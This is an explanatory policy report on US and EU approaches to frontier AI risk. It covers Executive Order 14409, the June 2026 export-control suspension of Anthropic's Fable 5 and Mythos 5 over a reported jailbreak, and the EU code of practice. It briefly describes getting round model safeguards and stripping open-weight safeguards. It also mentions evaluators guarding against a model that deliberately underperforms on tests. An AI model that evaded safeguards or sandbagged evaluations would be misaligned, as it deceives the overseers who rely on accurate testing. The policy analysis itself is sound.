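# Targeted and broad government approaches to AI risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity and credible risk assessment

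## What are targeted and broad approaches to AI risk?

Governments have taken two main approaches to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In a targeted approach, a government acts against a few named dangers, currently mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons, and usually covers only frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In broad regulation, a government makes rules for many kinds of harm, including hacking and weapons, discrimination in hiring or lending, manipulation of users, and loss of control (an AI system acting outside what its developers or users authorised, with no human attacker directing it). As of late 2026, the United States federal government is the leading example of the targeted approach. The European Union, through its AI Act, and several US states have chosen broad regulation.

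A government that takes the targeted approach still addresses other harms, mostly through existing law. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the American reasoning in May 2026 in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026). He thinks a single law for all of AI does not make sense. In his view, the Food and Drug Administration should regulate an AI medical diagnostic, the Federal Aviation Administration should regulate a commercial drone, and criminal law already applies to someone who commits a crime with a chatbot. He did want Congress to pass one national framework, partly to give parents more control over what their children see and partly to replace a patchwork of state laws. The two sides therefore disagree less about which harms matter than about where governments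 need new laws and institutions specifically for AI. Supporters of the targeted approach think existing law can handle most of the harms, while supporters of broad regulation doubt that it covers enough.

The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024) is an early argument for the targeted approach. American lawmakers had introduced more than 680 AI bills by April 2024, and the think tank judged many of them misplaced or too broad. It proposed concentrating on national security and a few acute problems, such as deepfake fraud, and otherwise leaving developers as much room to experiment as possible.

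### From "safety" to "security"

American policy was broader at first. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and workers as well as weapons. It also required developers to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute to test models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February 2025 the British government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and in June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; since autumn 2026, CAISSI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift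 from AI safety, meaning instilling human values in AI systems, to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

The testing itself changed less than the new names suggest. In November 2024, under Biden, the old institute formed a task force with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and others to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, the task force continued under CAISI and had grown to more than ten agencies. The Trump administration therefore kept a targeted programme that already existed within the broad one, while discarding much of the rest.

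### Three meanings of "narrow"

Both critics and admirers call the targeted approach narrow, which can mean at least three things. A measure may cover few dangers, cover few models, or have little legal force because companies can decline to take part or face no penalty if they fall short.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is narrow in three ways: it is mostly about cyber capabilities, it singles out the models that pass a classified test, and it relies on companies to submit them voluntarily. Other measures are narrow in some of these ways but not in others.

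- **One danger, two models, strong force.** On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, its own employees included, from two models with advanced cyber skills, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, recounts, Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer.
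- **One danger, every model, strong force.** Federal prosecutors can charge a hacker under the ordinary computer-crime statutes whichever model the hacker used.
- **Few developers, strong force.** The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House, one from each party, introduced in July 2026, includes an emergency power to shut models down. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, who had not yet studied the full text, noted that its complete licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.
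- **Many dangers, no force.** NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 deals with bias, privacy, security and physical safety, and no company has to follow it.

Distinguishing these kinds of narrowness matters because an objection to one often does not apply to another. If voluntary testing is too weak because developers can ignore it, the remedy is compulsory testing, and a government could require cyber tests without adding any rules on discrimination. The Manhattan Institute wanted oversight of only the strongest models, but it also wanted the law to require developers to report incidents. The Congressional Research Service also sees different kinds of weakness in Executive Order 14409. Major developers might decline to take part, which is a problem of legal force, and the criteria might catch too few models, which is a problem of coverage. Neither weakness concerns the number of dangers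 the order addresses.

Calls for a broader approach need the same care, because someone can want more breadth and still regard cyberattack as the pressing risk. In October 2026, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to the White House to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing cyber threat, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

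### Why cyberattack and biological weapons?

Other harms from AI are also serious, and some are more common. Governments that single out cyber and biological risks usually do so for four reasons, the first of which is the size of the possible harm. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further action by its maker, and a flaw in a popular operating system exposes every computer that runs it. MeriTalk's *Cairncross* describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, as able to find and exploit thousands of flaws across major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The biological evidence is less direct. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the policy research organisation RAND, opens with an experiment in which scientists used AI models to design entirely new viruses, but those viruses infect bacteria, not people.

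How governments can respond to AI harms also depends on who causes them. If a bank's lending software discriminates, a regulator can identify the bank and fine it. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service will not comply with a regulator, and the developer whose model they use has no authority over them. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around refusals. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, users can remove the safeguards entirely. The Manhattan Institute cites researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that AI is putting exploits once largely confined to sophisticated states within wide reach. According to MeriTalk, he added that much of what the models find is long-neglected flaws in old systems, and that fixing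 them is ordinary, overdue security work.

Both fields are also **dual use**: the same knowledge or tool can protect people or harm them. A model that can find a software flaw can help the owner patch it or an intruder exploit it. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND who earlier built up the federal government's capacity to test models for national security dangers, hopes AI will speed up cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and studies how the same progress could help someone build a weapon. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* rates the civilian benefit as substantial and the security risk as equally severe. A simple ban looks unattractive because it would also take these tools away from defenders. A developer can try to separate the uses instead. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, explained to Hendrix that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come from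 the same base, but Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive work and put a filter in front of it. Anthropic gave Mythos, which will write a working exploit on request, only to selected users.

Finally, governments know things about these subjects that companies do not. Intelligence agencies know which flaws their adversaries are exploiting, and national laboratories hold weapons knowledge that private testers may not see. This is why the federal testing task force includes the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that officials would also want to keep early knowledge of what new models can do private because it is strategically valuable for both cyber offence and defence.

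Nuclear and chemical weapons also meet most of these criteria, and federal testers cover them. But an atomic bomb requires material that states guard closely, so good advice alone helps an attacker less than it might with software or, conceivably, a pathogen.

### Capability, uplift and risk

Arguments about these dangers often confuse three quantities. Suppose a publisher releases a manual on picking locks, and locksmiths find that it gives correct instructions for 95 of 100 common locks (the numbers in this example are invented). That score measures the manual's **capability**, which is what it can do in a test.

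Suppose one group of beginners gets the manual and opens 50 locks out of 100, while a second group gets only the free videos already online and opens 40. The manual's **uplift** is the difference, 10 locks in 100. Uplift is always relative to the means people already have, so even an excellent manual has no uplift if the free videos are just as good.

**Risk** is the probability of a harm combined with its size, and to estimate it one has to know something about burglars. A rough formula is

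expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success.

Suppose 100 burglars a year try to pick a lock in some town, and each success costs the householder $5,000. With the videos alone, the expected loss is 100 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $200,000. With the manual, it is 100 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $250,000, so the manual adds $50,000. If 90 of those burglars would rather break a window, only ten use the manual, and the added loss falls to $5,000. The added risk is then a tenth as large, although the manual and its test scores haven't changed. If the manual instead leads a thousand more people to try picking locks, the risk rises steeply while the uplift measured in the test stays the same.

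AI testing has the same structure, with the added difficulty that nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do. The Manhattan Institute explains that developers can predict a model's general strength from its size, data and computing power, but discover its particular skills only by testing it after training. A high score in virology establishes a capability, but it does not measure how much the model would help a given attacker, how many such attackers exist, or whether they could get materials and make them work.

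### The position of Michael Kratsios

Kratsios has ranked the dangers more plainly than any other Trump administration official. In May 2026 he told a Milken Institute audience that recent debate had focused on cyber risk, "which obviously is here now". He said later models might be good at biological or nuclear work, so the government had to build the capacity to test across many fields. He also saw an opportunity in cybersecurity, because defenders already had access to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and could find and patch flaws before adversaries used them.

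He went further that summer in an interview with Luther Lowe at Startup School 2026, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Y Combinator (2026) released the recording on 18 August, with a chapter headed "Which AI Risks Are Overblown?" Two written summaries paraphrase his answer. According to Summify's *Michael Kratsios*, he named cyber and biological risk as the two primary concerns. He thought the alarm about biological risk in 2021 and 2022 had been somewhat overblown, but still wanted the government to build the capacity to test for it. According to MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears*, his reason was that people have warned of the threat for years and it has not materialised.

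That is some evidence about risk so far, but weaker evidence about what the models of 2026 would add, since they were not available in 2022. The administration may not be relying on it heavily. In August, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that growing fears of AI-enabled attacks were leading officials to revive biosecurity work, years after cuts to the departments responsible for it.

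Kratsios also opposes fixed thresholds. In MindStudio's account, he argued that technical progress soon makes any threshold outdated and that politicians then find it hard to change. He cited Biden's reporting rule, which used a fixed amount of computing power, and the EU AI Act, which he reportedly said was finished before ChatGPT existed. The EU actually adopted the Act in 2024, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, the European Commission's first draft did predate ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, so the example still partly supports his argument. Cairncross made the same argument more sharply in August, warning that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours, CIO Dive (2026) reported.

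It is unclear how far this objection goes. Executive Order 14409 itself depends on a threshold, because officials need some test result above which a model counts as covered. Kratsios seems to object specifically to a number fixed in public law. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) instead calls for clear triggers for action, set before a crisis, because he thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. A government could do this and still revise its tests every month, if it decided beforehand what to do when a model failed one.

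## How does the United States' targeted approach work?

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main legal text of the federal government's targeted approach. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Much of the five-page order concerns defending computers rather than testing models. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian government systems, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, and directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud.

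### The benchmark and the 30 days

Section 3 deals with the models themselves. Agencies led by the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security had until 1 August to develop a classified benchmarking process for testing a model's advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's assistant for science and technology, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Read literally, the text gives him the power to decide where the threshold lies, but that largely determines which models are covered. The agencies share their assessments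 with developers "as appropriate", so developers are not guaranteed to learn how their models did.

By the same date the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive a model early. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their security.

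The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order does not set how long the public must wait after that. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the framework does not let the government approve or block a launch. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

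The administration had considered stricter versions of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory, and in May Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day window. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he argued that developers can fit the 30 calendar days into their other pre-launch work, so the review need not delay them.

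Sacks also wrote that the framework applies only to models with a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities, not to incremental versions of existing models. The order itself contains no such limit, so it would seem to cover a model that crossed the NSA's threshold after a minor update, which Sacks's reading would exclude.

The order does not mention biology. A model could be very good at helping someone make a pathogen and still not count as a covered frontier model, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

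### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer called Alder is training a model called Heron. Alder plans to give Heron to several banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March. In December, Alder asks the government whether Heron is likely to count as a covered frontier model, and federal testers run the classified benchmark. In this example, the benchmark has 50 tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, and the threshold is 30 (the real tests and threshold are secret). Heron completes 34 tasks, so it is a covered frontier model.

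On 30 January Alder gives the government access to Heron. For the next 30 days testers examine how well it attacks and defends computer systems. They might discover that it can find a serious flaw in software that runs power stations. During the same weeks Alder and the officials settle the list of partners. Alder has proposed ten banks, and the officials would like to add a water utility. The partners get Heron on 1 March. They then have two weeks to find and repair flaws in their own systems before Alder launches the model on 15 March and others can use it to look for those flaws.

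Alder could have kept quiet in December, in which case the NSA might never have tested Heron before the launch, or it could have given the testers five days instead of 30. If the testers found something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, the order would give them no power to stop the launch. They could ask Alder to wait, or another department could act under another law. This last option matters most if Heron is an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after the launch on 15 March.

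Now suppose Heron completes only 20 of the 50 tasks but outperforms expert virologists on difficult laboratory problems. Under the order, it would be an ordinary model, so the NSA would not designate it and Alder would not need trusted partners.

### Testing for biological and chemical misuse

The government tests models for biological risks mainly through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, under a separate set of voluntary agreements. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the testing covered chemical and biological misuse as well as cyberattacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with those two companies give the government access to major new models before and after public release. It also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier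 developer.

CAISI therefore covers more dangers than the executive order does, but the consequences of a bad result are less definite. If CAISI found that Heron could help a novice culture a dangerous virus, its staff could tell Alder and other agencies. No provision like Section 3 would then give Heron a legal label or start a period of early access for defenders. The order does not name CAISI, though it gives a consulting role to the director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

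There are reasonable grounds for responding differently to cyber and biological risks, but they don't explain why the order sets no biological threshold. Early access for trusted partners works for software because a bank can use the model to find a flaw and install a patch within days. A hospital can't do anything comparable about a virus in the two weeks before a launch, so early access would achieve little for biology. Crossing a biological threshold could instead lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

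### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a separate directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

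A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot easily sort them by nationality. Even a list of customers would not have been enough, because an American firm may have built Fable into its sales software, and a foreign employee may use that software without knowing which model it uses. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients about these indirect connections. It also called the directive the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

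#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, such letters are fairly routine for shipments of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement by informing a company of it.

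It is less clear whether these powers apply to a chatbot. An American firm that ships a chip to another country is plainly exporting something, but when someone abroad uses Fable, the model stays on a server and only text crosses the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called it an unsettled question whether the provider has exported anything. The same question arises when the user is a foreign national in California. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, which left the question unresolved.

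The procedure was also quick and had few internal checks. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from those departments.

#### What set it off?

Anthropic and the government gave different accounts. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If Anthropic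 was right, the jailbreak provided little uplift and so added little to the danger, whatever it showed about Fable's filters.

Anthropic also distinguished this jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable, although it thought someone probably would in time.

The report on the technique came from Amazon, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She is an outside expert, but Anthropic gave her the report.

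Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, rejecting the suggestion that it rested on a phone call. When pressed on whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, handled assessments, and that the government makes its own independent assessments of frontier models.

These accounts are partly compatible. Amazon's report may have led officials to look at Fable again, and they may then have relied on their own findings. It is unclear whether those findings went beyond what Amazon had shown. Nearly all the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in describing the problem as minor. The government described its conclusion but not the evidence for it. The withdrawal notice, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable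 5 export restrictions*, refers to "diversion risks", the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them. That could mean officials were worried about who was using the models rather than about a jailbreak, or it could be the usual wording.

Earlier access would not obviously have prevented any of this. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The trouble began after the release, when someone else reported a technique.

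#### How it ended

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press reported that foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

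In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DW described. It also trained a new classifier, a filter that recognises and blocks a particular kind of request. Anthropic said the filter stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers had taken part in the testing. That figure covers one known technique, so it does not show how well Fable would resist a new one.

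Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic then promised designated government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. If this scale had existed on 12 June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have based their arguments on the same four measures.

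Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI restricted its model in response to a government request rather than an order. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of releasing the model to everyone as planned. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access process should become the long-term default, but called it the best way to reach wider availability. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI's voluntary restriction outlasted Anthropic's compulsory one by about a week.

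### Has the voluntary framework become a licence?

Several critics think the events of June in effect turned the framework into a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional, and it cites OpenAI's limited launch as evidence. It also says the administration's conduct starkly contradicted the order's promise not to create licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become involuntary preapproval.

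The contradiction is weaker in law than it sounds, because Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises. It does not stop the Commerce Department from demanding a licence under export law, and Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that other statutes give to departments. The government could therefore impose a licence requirement on Fable without breaching its own order. This offers developers little reassurance, since the order rules out only one way of blocking a model.

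The claim about pressure is harder to judge. OpenAI agreed to its limited launch two weeks after a rival lost access to its best models, and this probably played a part. But OpenAI was also working with the administration on the framework, according to Mayer Brown, and wanted a repeatable process for later releases. Two cases in one month, one of them a request, are also limited evidence of a lasting system.

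Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk before Mythos Preview appeared, and Anthropic had sued. Early access to a strong hacking model is valuable to a bank or a software maker, but the order contains no criteria for who should get it.

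Critics generally accept that the government should keep the power to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure and court review. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic asked for a similar statutory process, one that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the order has already laid the groundwork for a workable mandatory system, with a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could attach legal duties to that benchmark without extending the law to any other harm.

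### Gaps in coverage and money

The order's voluntary design leaves gaps even if the government never again uses export controls. Developers can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service adds that a review may be too short to find the risks. Unlike attackers, who would have no deadline, the testers in the example above had 30 days to get used to Heron, build tools around it and try the many ways users might combine it with other software.

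As more developers join the programme, the government would hold more sensitive detail about models and software flaws in a few places, making those places more attractive to foreign spies. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern too. Developers may also hesitate to take part because doing so could expose them to probing questions about their training data and the design of their models.

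The order relies on funds that Congress has already appropriated, and the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear what resources the agencies have to build the benchmark. Those resources matter because a benchmark needs constant upkeep. Models that fail today's tasks may complete all of them in six months, and then the benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

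Some reports claim that the framework excludes Chinese models. People outside government and the companies involved can't easily check this, because the White House had still not published the framework in mid-October. At that point, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. The executive order does not exempt Chinese models. Its benchmark applies to "AI models", whoever made them, and the NSA could presumably download and test a Chinese open-weight model like any other.

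A company in Beijing has little reason to volunteer its model to the NSA 30 days early, so American testers would normally see the model when everyone else does. Export controls would not help, because they only restrict foreign access to American models. If a Chinese open-weight model is nearly as good at hacking as Fable, withholding Fable from an attacker lowers the risk only a little. Stratfor also warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese developers win foreign markets.

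### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In autumn 2026 the administration added two measures that covered a broader subject than the June order but had even less legal force. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

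The NSA's benchmark tests what a model can do, whereas an auditor under the Accord would examine how a company controls its own work. This could help with dangers that a cyber test misses, including loss of control, but only if the auditor is free to criticise the company and someone acts on the criticism. A company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a promise to the President.

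On 4 October Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in technology. The Force includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

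The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how much responsibility the government should have for them. If the 120 days began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, although the administration can extend the work or transfer it to an agency. The charter also calls for a review of how the government receives reports of hacks, breaches and other incidents. Separately, the White House has commissioned a risk report from the President's science advisers.

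The Force will probably not propose compulsory testing. Its charter seeks improvements under existing authorities, and officials said the Force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because American leadership would make it easier to deal with dangers from adversaries. The Force's review of incident reporting could still give the government better information about what goes wrong.

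The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign states and criminal organisations, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Under its founding memorandum, the group is also responsible for writing guidance for prosecutors and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

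## How do broader AI laws deal with the same risks?

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. The rules on uses apply whichever model a company builds on, and they account for most of the Act's reputation for breadth. The rules on models apply regardless of how people use them. They address many of the same risks as the American tests for cyber and biological misuse, but they are compulsory.

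### The EU's rules for uses of AI

The EU AI Act bans a short list of practices. Since February 2025, for example, companies in the EU may not use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause them significant harm, or to read their employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including software that sorts job applications, rates borrowers, marks exams or helps run critical infrastructure, and AI components in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies may sell these systems, but they must first assess the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can supervise the system. A small statistical program that ranks job applicants falls under these rules even though it cannot write an exploit.

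Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and from August 2027 to products. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from December 2026. In late 2026, the EU can therefore enforce its duties for frontier models but not most of its rules on hiring or lending software, the part of the Act that differs most from the American approach.

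### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for their developers: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure against theft and tampering.

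The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out these duties in detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the duties and prove in some other way that they comply. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in English, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

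- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the code suggests considering areas such as discrimination, privacy, mental health and the concentration of power. But another risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Ordinary chatbot bias would probably fail the first condition, because weaker models have it too. The EU's rules for frontier models are therefore narrower than the Act as a whole.

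#### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Executive Order 14409 would not cover the version of the hypothetical model Heron that failed the cyber benchmark but outperformed expert virologists. If Heron's developer, Alder, had signed the code and wanted to sell the model in Europe, it would have to complete a full assessment before launch.

Alder would first write scenarios, such as one in which a student with no training in virology uses Heron to culture a dangerous virus. It would then gather evidence from tests of Heron and from other sources, such as records of past incidents and studies of other models' abilities. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out Heron's abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, about as long as the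 30 calendar days in the American order.

Next, Alder models how the harm could come about and estimates its probability and severity. The code allows either a verbal score, such as "moderate", or a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. Allowing both is realistic because so little is known about some of these probabilities, but two developers could report similar evidence in forms that can't be compared.

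Alder must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It needs a safety framework with measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, defined mainly by capability, and at least one tier must be higher than Heron has reached. Suppose a model is in tier 1 if it helps trained biologists work faster, and in tier 2 if it lets a novice complete the work. If Heron falls just short of tier 2, Alder must still leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something and users may get round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, Alder must hold back or restrict Heron, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

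Alder, not an official, decides how much risk is acceptable. It chooses the tiers, justifies them and judges whether Heron meets them. The code can keep up with new models partly because it leaves so much to developers, but this means a company that wants to launch a model is assessing its own work. The main checks are outside testers and a report to the regulator.

#### Outside evaluators and the report to the AI Office

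Independent evaluators must also test Heron, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process, or Alder searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. Alder selects the evaluators, but they may not depend on it financially or operationally. After the launch, Alder must give outside evaluators free access to Heron, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

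Alder sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, Alder explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Alder includes all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can read what Heron wrote instead of relying on a score. Alder updates the report whenever Heron changes materially, and in most cases at least every six months while Heron is among Alder's most capable models.

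Developers must send the AI Office their report by the day of the launch, though a developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch, so the EU, like the United States, does not formally require a licence to release a model. Developers may redact the report only where national security law requires it, so an American company might have to leave out anything it had learned from the NSA's classified tests.

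The public sees much less, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving a model. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights.

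#### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

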